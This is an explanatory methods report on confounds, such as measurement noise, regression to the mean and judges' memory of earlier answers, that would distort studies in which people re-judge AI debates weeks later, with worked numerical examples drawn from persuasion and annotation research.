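# Confounds in Delayed Re-judging Studies of AI Debate Judges

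## What a delayed re-judging study measures

In a delayed re-judging study, people who have judged a debate between two AI systems judge the same question again days, weeks or months later. Researchers would run one to find out whether judges keep their verdicts after the debate's immediate persuasive effect has faded. Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no such study of AI debates. Evidence on what could go wrong in one therefore comes from related work, mostly experiments on AI persuasion, survey panels, repeated annotation and repeated medical reading, and only partly applies to debate. The judges are people because a model with no memory of the first session would only produce another sample, however long the delay.

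### Debate and the first verdict

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone decides which answer is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer tends to win. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) lets AI debaters revise their arguments but never concede, and the judge finishes by assigning a probability to each answer. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did worse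 with a consultant who had the wrong answer half the time than with a debate.

Developers can also train models on such verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) treat debate as a way to produce reward labels, the scores a model learns from. The training signal then includes any part of a verdict that would have faded with time.

Some of a debate's effect on the judge may be short-lived. Judges in these experiments answer within minutes of the last argument, when they still remember the debate well and have had little time to think of replies. They have also just seen the evidence as the debaters chose to present it, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of even truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it.

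Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much an attitude change can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate a policy stance from 0 to 100, talk by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated their attitudes again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a larger share, 36% to 42%, remained after one month.

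Effects do not always fade, though. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system raised participants' intellectual humility, and the gain over the control group was as large after 14 days as on the first day, although the confidence interval on the change allows for a loss of nearly half. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. They had expected it to, because attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last.

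All of these participants heard only one side. In a debate, the judge's net movement is the difference between the effects of two opposing debaters, so it is hard to predict from one-sided results how much of it will last. As a simplification, suppose one debater moves the average judge 30 points toward an answer and the other moves the judge 20 points back, for a net movement of 10. If 40% of each effect lasts, 4 points remain. If 50% of the first effect and 40% of the second last, 7 points remain, but if those two rates are swapped, only 2 do. The one-month figure of about 40% is therefore reasonable for planning, but it is a poor basis for forecasting how much of a debate judge's net movement will last.

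### What the existing studies measured

*Confirmation bias* (2025) observes that researchers on scalable oversight have rarely investigated human bias. Two recent experiments investigated it in human judges, and both recorded the judges' beliefs before and after the debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, during which the judge could question either, and afterwards the judge answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

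*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger gain in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life, in which each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The paper's 507 participants were spread across five experiments, and the gain was measured on the 92 judges who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, as 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), though 92 judges is a small sample for estimating how much debate helps.

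Neither experiment has a delayed wave (a wave is one occasion when researchers question the judges). Rahman and colleagues collected the final judgment at the end of a session that lasted about 11 minutes on average. Carro and colleagues collected theirs straight after the debate and an attention check. Some of their other participants gave a third judgment after a group discussion in the same sitting, but this measures the effect of further discussion, since little time had passed.

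Both experiments also lack a control group that answered the question twice with no AI argument in between. About a quarter of the judgments changed during the session in each experiment, and it is unknown how many would have changed without the argument. The lack of a control group would matter much more in a study with a delay, because a person's opinion can change for many other reasons in a month.

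### The design, step by step

This report uses the following example throughout, with invented numbers. Judges rate from 0 to 100 how likely a given answer is to be correct, and a rating above 50 counts as a verdict for that answer.

1. Every judge gives a prior rating. The average is 45, both in the group that will read a debate and in a control group that will not.
2. The debate group reads a debate on the question.
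3. Immediately afterwards the judges give their first verdict. The debate group now averages 55 and the control group still 45.
4. Four weeks pass, during which the researchers have no view of what the judges read, discuss or forget.
5. At the second wave the judges give a delayed verdict on the same question. The debate group averages 49 and the control group 45.

A delayed re-judging study has to ask judges the same question again to measure whether they change their earlier judgments. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged new items without AI help over four weeks, and their accuracy on these items declined. The decline is evidence about their skill, but it doesn't show whether anyone reversed an earlier judgment.

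Each rating in the example also contains momentary error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a judge could rate the question many times, with no change of mind and no memory of earlier ratings, about two thirds of the ratings would fall within 10 points of that judge's own average. For a single judge, the error is as large as the whole immediate effect of the debate. It mostly averages out in a group, and with 400 judges it typically shifts the mean by only about half a point.

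### Three quantities that a study might estimate

"Checking whether the verdict lasts" could mean any of three things, and a study that is good for one may be useless for another.

The first is how much of the debate's effect remains. This is a fact about groups, and the natural measure is the persistence ratio: the delayed difference between the debate and control groups, divided by the immediate difference. Write D for the debate group's mean and C for the control group's, with 1 for the first verdict and 2 for the delayed one:

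persistence ratio = (D₂ − C₂) / (D₁ − C₁) = (49 − 45) / (55 − 45) = 0.40

So 40% of the effect remains, a quantity that persuasion researchers already report, sometimes as a "retention ratio". The ratio can be imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues found a delayed effect of 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. That interval corresponds to 3% to 26% of the original effect, even if we treat the original effect as known exactly. When the immediate effect is small, the ratio can take almost any value, because its denominator is close to zero.

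The second quantity is how stable one judge's verdict is. The simplest measure is the share of judges who flip, meaning that their delayed verdict differs from their first. The persistence ratio does not determine this share. Suppose 60 of 100 judges choose the correct answer at first. If 15 of those 60 switch to the wrong answer over the next four weeks and 15 of the other 40 switch to the right one, accuracy stays at 60% even though 30% of the judges have flipped. It is also possible for every judge to flip while part of the effect persists. If every judge in the debate group gave exactly the group's average rating, all of them would flip when it fell from 55 to 49, because it would cross 50, but 40% of the effect would remain.

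The third is what the judge thinks after reflection, which is probably what most people hope a delay will reveal. But a delay gives judges time to reflect without ensuring that they do. A judge who never thinks about supersonic aircraft again will return after four weeks remembering fewer of the arguments, with a view no better considered than before. Further thought also doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Carro and colleagues let groups of human judges discuss the question after the debate, average confidence rose from about 66 to 71, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. To measure reflective judgment, researchers have to get judges to reflect, and the material they show judges at the second wave then matters a great deal.

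The right quantity to measure depends on the worry behind the study. The persistence ratio suits someone who fears that AI systems will permanently shift public opinion. Flips matter more to a developer who trains a model on individual verdicts, since a label that the same judge would reverse next month is noisy. If the purpose of oversight is to find out what people would endorse on careful thought, only the third quantity is adequate, and it is the hardest to measure.

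### Why fading does not mean that the first verdict was wrong

The averages of 45, 55 and 49 in the running example don't show whether the debate helped or misled the judges, because the example doesn't specify whether the answer they rated was true. If it was true, the debate brought the judges closer to the truth, and four weeks of forgetting erased most of the gain. If it was false, the debate misled them, and they had mostly recovered four weeks later.

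People often forget good arguments. One question in Carro and colleagues' dataset concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debater with the true answer cites the 1973 ban and notes that Concorde was already a working aircraft. A judge might find this decisive, forget the details within a month, and return to an earlier hunch that such aircraft never quite worked, making the delayed verdict worse than the first.

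Persistence also proves little, since a false claim can be memorable. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact, and that participants could barely tell which persuaders were saying untrue things. These results concern immediate effects, so they don't show that false claims last as long as true ones, but they make it unsafe to assume that false claims fade.

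On questions with a known answer, researchers can directly compare the accuracy of the first and delayed verdicts, but accuracy can fall even when right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to flip. Rahman and colleagues measured 70.1% accuracy after debate. If one in five of both the right and the wrong verdicts later flipped, delayed accuracy would be 0.701 × 0.8 + 0.299 × 0.2, or about 62%. Accuracy would drop by 8 points because there were more right verdicts to lose. Wrong verdicts would have to flip about 2.3 times as often as right ones for accuracy to stay the same.

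### Five confounds

Before anyone can interpret a change or a lack of change, there are five other things that could have produced it:

- Momentary error makes some judges flip whose view has not moved, so verdicts look less stable than they are, while the persistence ratio of a whole group becomes less certain without moving much in either direction.
- Regression to the mean appears when researchers pick out judges with extreme first ratings, for instance those whom the debate seemed to move most; their next ratings tend to lie nearer the average, and this looks like fading.
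- Memory of the earlier verdict works in the opposite direction, because a judge who recalls the first answer and repeats it looks stable whether or not the arguments still convince.
- The loss of judges between waves can bias the result either way: the ratio comes out too high if the judges whom the debate persuaded lastingly are the likeliest to return, and too low if they are the likeliest to drop out.
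- News, web searches and conversation during the interval can also push either way, depending on whether they support or contradict the answer that the judge chose.

These can hide one another. In the running example, suppose the debate group's views had fallen back to 47, but memory of the first verdict raised their ratings by two points. The group would average 49, and the researchers would report that 40% of the effect remained when the true figure was 20%.

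## Test-retest noise and regression to the mean

### Flips without a change of mind

Some judges will flip even if nothing happens between the two waves. Take a judge who leans toward answer A, but not firmly. On any one occasion this judge picks A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The two verdicts differ if the judge picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so

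chance of a flip = 2p(1 − p)

If a judge picks a given side with probability p on each occasion, the chance that the two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p). With no change of mind, that chance is 42% at p = 0.7, 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99. The formula assumes the two verdicts are independent, which they aren't if the judge remembers the first one and repeats it.

In the running example, p depends on how far a judge's average rating is from 50. With an error standard deviation of 10, a judge who averages 63 gives a rating above 50 about 90% of the time. One who averages 55 does so only about 69% of the time, and has a 43% chance of flipping.

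Using the share of judges who chose A as each judge's p can give a badly wrong estimate of how many will flip. When 90% of a group chose A, 18% will flip if every judge has p = 0.9, but none will if nine in ten are certain of A and the rest are certain of B.

The example needs a few more numbers to give a figure for the whole debate group. A judge's true rating is the judge's own average, free of momentary error. "True" here has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. Suppose true ratings have variance 300 before the debate, and the debate shifts them by an amount that averages 10 points, has a standard deviation of 10, and is unrelated to the judge's starting rating. After the debate, true ratings have variance 300 + 100 = 400. Momentary error adds 100, so the observed ratings have variance 500.

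If these ratings are roughly normally distributed, about 20% of the group would flip at the second wave even if no judge's true rating had moved, about 10% in each direction. If every judge's true rating instead fell by 6 points over the four weeks, the mean would fall from 55 to 49 and 60% of the debate's average effect would disappear, but the share who flip would rise only to about 22%. The direction of the flips would change much more, with about 16% of judges going from above 50 to below and 6% going the other way.

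The total number of flips is therefore a poor measure of fading, and researchers should count the two directions separately. Comparing the two directions also works within a session. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, far more judges switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, whereas noise alone would have produced roughly equal numbers.

Researchers can't tell from two verdicts per judge how much of the flipping is noise. A flip rate of 18% fits equally well with judges who never change their minds but give their usual verdict with probability 0.9 each time, and with judges whose verdicts have no noise but 18% of whom really changed their minds. Telling these apart requires extra measurements or an estimate of the error from elsewhere.

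### Reliability and kappa

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between judges:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The debate group's reliability was 300 / 400 = 0.75 for prior ratings and 400 / 500 = 0.8 for first verdicts. It rose because the debate spread out the judges' true ratings, so the same error made up a smaller part of the total variance, not because the judges became more careful. In a group of like-minded judges with a true variance of only 100, the same error would give a reliability of 0.5. A reliability figure from another group of judges, or even from another question, may therefore not apply.

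If true ratings don't change between two waves, the correlation between the two sets of ratings equals the reliability, so researchers often use a test-retest correlation to estimate reliability.

For verdicts, as opposed to ratings, the usual counterpart is kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, gives the general formula:

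kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose half the judges pick A with probability 0.9 and the other half pick B with probability 0.9. First and delayed verdicts agree 82% of the time. Each answer gets half the verdicts overall, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If every judge instead picks A with probability 0.9, agreement is still 82%, but chance agreement is now 0.9² + 0.1², which is also 82%, so kappa is zero. These judges are as consistent as the others, but they all lean the same way, so a judge's first verdict doesn't help predict that judge's second one.

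The raw flip rate is the more useful measure for a developer who wants to know how often a training label would come out differently next month. Kappa and reliability are more useful for determining whether differences between judges are real.

### Separating error from change with three waves

In a study of persuasion, true ratings change between waves, so the correlation between two waves reflects both measurement error and real change. The correlation between observed ratings equals reliability × stability, where stability is the correlation between true ratings at the two waves. The observed correlation alone can't determine both values. A correlation of 0.64 could mean a reliability of 0.64 and no change in the judges' relative positions, or perfect measurement and considerable change in those positions.

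The sociologist David Heise published a way out in 1969, which needs a third wave. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the derivation. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the ratings at waves 1 and 2, and s₁₂ the stability between those waves, and so on:

r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

If we multiply the first two equations and divide by the third, the stabilities cancel:

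reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If the correlation is 0.64 between the first and second waves, 0.72 between the second and third, and 0.576 between the first and third, the reliability is 0.64 × 0.72 / 0.576 = 0.8. The stability is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8 from the first wave to the second and 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9 from the second to the third. A researcher who took the first correlation as the reliability would attribute 36% of the variance to error, whereas this method gives 20%. R Documentation's *heise* describes a ready-made function for the calculation.

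The correction can be large. In one of Valera's examples, 74 adults took a knowledge test before a training course on family planning, straight after it and six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated at 0.59, which on its own would suggest a poor test, but the three-wave estimate of reliability was 0.98, apparently because the course had changed who knew most. In another example, with 30 school pupils and an attitude scale, the method gave a stability above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so estimates from small samples need caution.

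The method rests on three assumptions:

- Reliability is the same at all three waves. A variant that Wiley and Wiley published in 1970 assumes equal error variance instead. That is a better fit for the running example, where the error stays the same size while the spread of opinion grows.
- The errors at different waves are unrelated to each other and to the true ratings.
- The true rating at the third wave depends on the first wave only through the second.

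Fading is likely to violate the last of these assumptions in a debate study. If judges forget the arguments and drift back toward what they thought beforehand, the delayed rating depends directly on the prior rating. In the running example, the three waves are the prior rating, first verdict and delayed verdict. If each judge keeps 40% of the true change that the debate produced, Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.68, while the true reliabilities at the three waves are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.76. Wiley and Wiley's variant does no better, estimating the error variance at 160 when it is 100. Both methods count some of the fading as noise.

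*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that small violations of the assumed process of change can greatly bias the reliability estimate, and that the estimate is very imprecise when stability is low. Heise's method seems better suited to three ratings taken before the debate, or to ratings from judges who read no debate, than to ratings taken before and after it.

Amidei proposes a consistency check that needs no second wave. If someone prefers item 1 to item 2, item 2 to item 3, and item 3 to item 1, at least one of the three judgments is inconsistent with the others. The check does not suit debate verdicts very well. When judges must always choose a side, random choices are consistent in 6 of 8 cases, and Amidei considers the measure unsuitable when choices are forced. A judge who read three separate debates might also contradict earlier choices because one debater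 argued unusually well.

### How often people disagree with themselves

The nearest evidence on the size of the noise comes from annotation, in which people label texts to train or test language models. Researchers occasionally ask the same people to label the same texts again, with nobody arguing for either label in between. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how consistently people repeated their labels. Most of the papers that gave enough detail had repeated the items within a single session, when people may remember their answers.

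The closest match to a two-way verdict is a hate speech labeling task. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked bilingual speakers of German and English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then to label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 annotators who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. By the flip formula, we would see that rate of agreement if every annotator had a preferred label for each text and gave it 85% of the time.

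Annotators saw half the texts in the other language the second time, but agreement was slightly higher for those texts, so the language change does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Agreement ranged from 20% to 92% across individual annotators. The lowest figure is far below what guessing between two options would produce, so it probably reflects a systematic reversal, such as misreading the answer options, rather than momentary error. Majority labels were much more consistent than individual labels, with 88.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77, because errors partly cancel in a group.

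*Consistency is Key* reports almost the same figure for other tasks. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 items, 50 from each of four tasks, and labelled them again two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time, ranging from 69.2% on a sentiment task to 80.5% on a grammatical one. Linguists usually consider two of the four tasks objective. But the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, and two of the tasks offered three labels instead of two, so ordinary items would probably show less inconsistency.

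About a quarter of these labels changed with no argument, roughly the same share as changed during the debate sessions of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a judge who answers twice within minutes remembers the first answer far better than an annotator does after two weeks. Still, the shares are similar enough that it is hard to conclude much from the number of changed verdicts without looking at their direction.

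In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, and later rated some of the pairs again in reversed order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. With only 24 cases, the true rate of exact repetition for overall similarity could be anywhere from about half to about four fifths. Such small moves are less of a concern for studies that analyse ratings than for studies that analyse verdicts, because one point is enough to flip the verdict of anyone next to the dividing line.

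Consistency also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a single expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven functions in the story, and repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert cut the texts in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but labelled the segments less consistently (0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the labels. One reader can't establish a general pattern, but the case suggests that a debate judge might reliably repeat a verdict while giving different reasons for it, so a study that collects both should estimate the noise in each.

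These figures may not carry over fully to debate. Annotators work through dozens or hundreds of short items and may not care much about any of them. A debate judge spends several minutes on one question and hears the case for each side, which could make the verdict more consistent. But debate questions are supposed to be ones the judge can't settle alone, so p should be close to 0.5 on many of them. Agreement of 75% is a reasonable planning figure, but each study needs to measure its own rate.

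The length of the delay also matters. *Consistency is Key* cites two earlier experiments in which agreement fell as the interval grew, one over minutes to days and the other from one week to a month. The hate-speech study found no further decline after the first two weeks, though it had few data points. A decline in agreement might occur because annotators forget their earlier answers, because their views really change, or both.

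### Noise or learning

An annotator who has labeled 200 texts might judge the first 30 better the second time. The second labels would then differ from the first because the annotator had improved, so it would be a mistake to treat every difference as error.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Each of 25 annotators marked which of 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, appeared in 30 invented dialogues. They then spent two weeks labelling about 175 others before labelling the first 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their technique labels. Their self-agreement was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure.

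Random noise should replace one label with another about as often as the reverse. Here the total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 and then 1,816), but annotators used the label "Labeling" 46% more often at the second pass and "Liking" 25% less often. In 15 cases they replaced "Liking" with "Labeling". The psychologists and communication experts among them also listed more consequences per dialogue (3.27, up from 2.28), while the other annotators listed about the same number as before. This looks like learning, or at least a shared change in how people used the categories. A question-and-answer session after the first pass may have contributed.

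The evidence that the later labels were better is weaker. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. A language model given 30 of the later examples identified techniques slightly better than one given the earlier labels (a similarity score of 0.536 against 0.521). The annotators also felt more confident, but confidence is a poor guide, since Carro and colleagues found that group discussion raised it without improving accuracy. It seems that the experts learned something and that much of the relabelling was still noise.

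Learning from practice should be negligible for a judge who reads one debate and comes back a month later, but it could be substantial for a standing panel that judges debates every week. Researchers can test for it on questions with known answers, because learning should raise accuracy between waves, while noise leaves accuracy unchanged on average.

### Regression to the mean

The error makes individual judges look inconsistent, but it doesn't shift the average unless researchers select judges by their results. Revelle and Condon's *Reliability* lists "regression artifacts" among the consequences of low reliability, and these artifacts follow from the error model above.

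Suppose the researchers follow the judges who rated the answer 80 after the debate, to learn what happens to strongly convinced judges. Some of these judges have true ratings near 75 and erred upward, while others have true ratings near 85 and erred downward. The group's mean is 55, so more judges have true ratings near 75 than near 85. Upward errors therefore outnumber downward ones among the judges who gave an 80.

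To find the size of the effect, divide the covariance of true and observed ratings by the variance of the observed ratings. The covariance is just the true variance, 400, because the error is unrelated to the true rating. Dividing by 500 gives 0.8, which is the reliability. So

expected true rating = mean + reliability × (observed rating − mean) = 55 + 0.8 × (80 − 55) = 75

On a retest the judges make new errors, which average zero, so the group that averaged 80 will average about 75 even with no fading. The length of the delay doesn't matter, and the same 5-point drop would appear within an hour if the judges could forget their first answer. Likewise, judges who first rated the answer 30 will rise to an average of 35.

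Any real fading adds to the fall from regression to the mean. If each judge keeps 40% of the true change, the judges observed at 80 will average 66 at the second wave. Of their 14-point fall, 5 points are regression to the mean and 9 are fading. A researcher who attributed the whole fall to fading would overstate the fading by more than half.

Many researchers would rather select the judges whom the debate moved most. This makes matters worse, since an observed shift contains two errors, one in the prior rating and one in the first verdict. The variance of observed shifts is the change variance plus twice the error variance, 100 + 2 × 100 = 300. A judge's shift can be large because the debate was persuasive, because the first verdict came out too high, or because the prior rating came out too low. The part that belongs to the first verdict, and that will disappear on a retest, is

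expected fall = (observed shift − mean shift) × error variance / (change variance + 2 × error variance)

Judges who appeared to move 40 points, when the average was 10, will fall back by 10 points on average even if the debate's effect does not fade. This is their 30-point excess over the average, multiplied by the error variance of a single rating (100) and divided by the variance of the observed changes (300). Their true change averaged only 20 points, because another 10 came from prior ratings that were too low.

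The error in the prior rating remains at the second wave because the researchers still compare against that same rating. If the debate's effect doesn't fade at all, these judges will seem to have kept 30 of their 40 points, or 75%. If it disappears completely, they will still seem to have kept 10 points, or 25%. In this example, selecting on the observed shift pulls every estimate of persistence toward 50%.

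Regression to the mean probably occurred when annotators re-rated part of an Estonian dataset. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them re-rated 250 of the texts, including 220 chosen because one annotator's score had differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The correlation between the two annotators' scores on these 250 texts rose from 0.148 to 0.678.

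Regression to the mean predicts much the same jump in agreement even if the annotators had not improved. Texts chosen for extreme disagreement are ones on which somebody made a large error, and those errors don't recur. On all 1,000 texts, the first ratings of the same two annotators had correlated at 0.627, so the re-rating brought agreement back to about its ordinary level. The paper does not discuss this explanation. It mainly cites the order of the texts, because one annotator suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. Such an order effect would be a momentary error, so the two explanations are compatible.

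One annotator's two sets of scores correlated at 0.579, and the other's at 0.419. These figures would be misleading estimates of reliability for the whole dataset. If errors are independent, the correlation between two annotators can't exceed their average reliability. The two annotators correlated at 0.678 at the second rating, which implies an average reliability of at least 0.678 there. The self-correlations are lower, probably because one of the two scores in each comparison comes from texts chosen for their errors.

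### Following only the flips, or only the strongest debates

Verdicts regress to the mean, as ratings do. Suppose 1,000 judges each pick A with probability 0.9 every time they are asked, and their underlying views never change. At the second wave, 180 of them flip, 90 from A to B and 90 from B to A. If the researchers question only those 180 a third time, 81 of the 90 who had moved to B now pick A again. The researchers could easily report that nine in ten of these judges reconsidered after being persuaded, when none had been persuaded at all. Across all 180, half change their verdict again, compared with 18% of judges in general. The same thing happens if the researchers follow up only judges who switched during the original debate.

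Noise can also make judges seem to catch their mistakes on reflection. It leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so equal numbers of judges flip from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Because fewer judges start with wrong verdicts, those verdicts flip at a higher rate. At the accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' study, wrong verdicts would flip 2.3 times as often as right ones through noise alone. To show that delay corrects mistakes, a study would have to find that accuracy went up.

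Researchers may also select whole debates, for example by running many and paying for a second wave only on those with the largest immediate effects. Suppose the true effects average 10 points across debates, with a standard deviation of 4, and each debate has 25 judges who read it and 25 who serve as controls. With the variances of the running example, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 6 points, so most of the variation in measured effects between debates is due to chance.

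Take a debate with an observed effect of 23. On average, such a debate has a true effect of 14. Another 7 points come from who happened to be in the two groups, for instance judges who already favoured the answer or whom this debate suited unusually well. The last 2 points are momentary error. How much disappears at the second wave depends on who answers:

- If the same judges return and nothing fades, the effect will be about 21, since only the momentary error has gone. The 7 points of luck in the make-up of the groups are still there and inflate both the immediate and the delayed effect.
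- If new judges supply the delayed ratings, the effect will be about 14. The persistence ratio comes out at 14 / 23, or 61%, with no fading at all.

Selection alone can therefore reduce an effect by two fifths in the second design. Larger groups reduce the problem. With 400 judges in each group, the standard error is 1.5 points, and a debate that scores 23 has an expected true effect of more than 21.

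### What researchers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to re-interview every judge. Errors average out across a whole group, so the debate group in the example stays at 55 if nothing fades. However, the researchers must pay for second interviews with many judges whose ratings barely moved, and selection bias can return if some judges decline to come back. Re-interviewing everyone also doesn't help if the researchers later sort the results by first rating and conclude that the most convinced judges faded fastest, because regression to the mean will nearly always make it look that way.

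If researchers want to study only the convinced judges, they can select on one measurement and estimate from another. The judges rate the question twice after the debate. Those who give 80 the first time enter the follow-up, and their second rating, which should average 75, becomes the starting point for measuring fading. However, two ratings a few minutes apart may share an error because the judge remembers the first one. If so, the second will be nearer to 80 than it should be, and some regression will remain. To study the strongest debates, researchers can similarly use half of the judges to pick them and the other half to measure both immediate and delayed effects, though splitting the judges makes both steps less precise.

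Averaging two baseline ratings, as is often suggested, halves the baseline's error variance, from 100 to 50, and gives a better estimate of how far each judge moved. But it doesn't reduce the error in the first verdict, which is the error that disappears on a retest. Fewer judges will show an observed shift as large as 40, but for those who do, the expected fall rises from 10 points to 12, because less of their excess shift can now come from error in the baseline. Averaging two first verdicts and keeping a single baseline reduces the expected fall to 6 points. If nothing happened between two baseline ratings, they can also be used to estimate the error variance, as half the variance of the difference between them.

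With that estimate, researchers can calculate how far the selected judges should regress and count only the rest of the drop as fading. For the judges who fell from 80 to 66, the predicted rating is 75, which leaves 9 points of fading. This result is sensitive to the reliability used. At 0.7 the predicted rating is 72.5 and the fading is 6.5 points, and at 0.9 they are 77.5 and 11.5. An uncertainty of 0.1 in either direction is modest given the problems with Heise's method, but it makes the highest estimate of fading nearly double the lowest.

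The model also assumes that errors are the same size everywhere on the scale and equally likely to go up or down. Neither assumption can hold near the ends, where a judge at 100 can only err downward. Some people use the ends heavily, and one of the Estonian annotators scored 625 of the 1,000 texts exactly 0 or 100. For judges like that, researchers would do better to use verdicts, or to estimate the expected regression directly from how the scores of similar judges changed between two ratings when those judges had no reason to change their minds.

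## Remembering the earlier verdict, and what recall prompts can show

Momentary error produces flips even when judges haven't changed their minds. Memory can instead prevent flips, because a judge who remembers the first verdict can repeat it without reconsidering the question.

### Three routes to the same verdict

A judge may repeat a verdict because the judge still believes it, for instance because the point about Concorde still seems decisive.

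A judge can also save effort by copying its earlier verdict, which gives no new information about what the judge thinks. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, describe this shortcut in surveys, where people who remember their answer to a question may give it again instead of working out a new one.

A judge may also reconsider, lean the other way, and still repeat the old verdict to avoid looking inconsistent. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) cites psychological studies in which about half of the participants strongly preferred consistency. People with a stronger preference also tend to give more similar answers when they fill in a questionnaire twice. Like copying, this requires memory, because judges can only try to match a verdict they remember or think they remember.

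Belief and copying can be hard to tell apart even in principle. Suppose a judge has forgotten every argument but remembers choosing A after reading the whole debate. The judge could reasonably trust that verdict, having known more about the question then than now. This judge sincerely believes A, and anyone who fears that AI systems will permanently shift people's opinions should count that as persistence. But a developer who wants to know whether reconsidering the debate would produce the same training label learns nothing from the repeated verdict, because the judge hasn't reconsidered the debate.

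### What copying does to the results

Suppose a share m of the judges repeat their first verdict because they remember it, whether to save effort or to look consistent, and the rest flip at rate f. Then

observed flip rate = (1 − m) × f

If 40% of judges copy their earlier verdict and the others flip 30% of the time, the observed flip rate is 0.6 × 30% = 18%. Noise alone produces the same rate when nobody copies and every judge gives their usual answer with probability 0.9. The rate is also 18% if 64% of judges copy and the rest toss a coin. A flip rate of 18% is therefore compatible with judges who are fairly firm and with judges who have no view.

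The formula assumes that the judges who copy would otherwise have flipped at the same rate, f, as those who don't. But the judges who copy may hold their verdicts more firmly. If the 40% who copy would otherwise have flipped only 10% of the time, the flip rate without copying would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, and copying would hide 4 points of flipping instead of 12.

Copying also inflates the persistence ratio. If copying is unrelated to how far a judge's view has moved,

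observed persistence = m + (1 − m) × persistence without copying

In the running example, if a quarter of the debate group copied their first ratings, that would be enough to raise a ratio of 20% to the observed 40%. If two in five copied, memory could account for the whole 40%.

Copying also interferes with the corrections for noise, because a judge who copies a rating copies the error in it. If a quarter of judges copy and nothing fades, judges selected for a first rating of 80 will average about 76 on a retest instead of 75. Researchers who use the two ratings to calculate the error variance will estimate it at 75 instead of 100, and will then attribute too much of any later movement to real changes of mind rather than noise.

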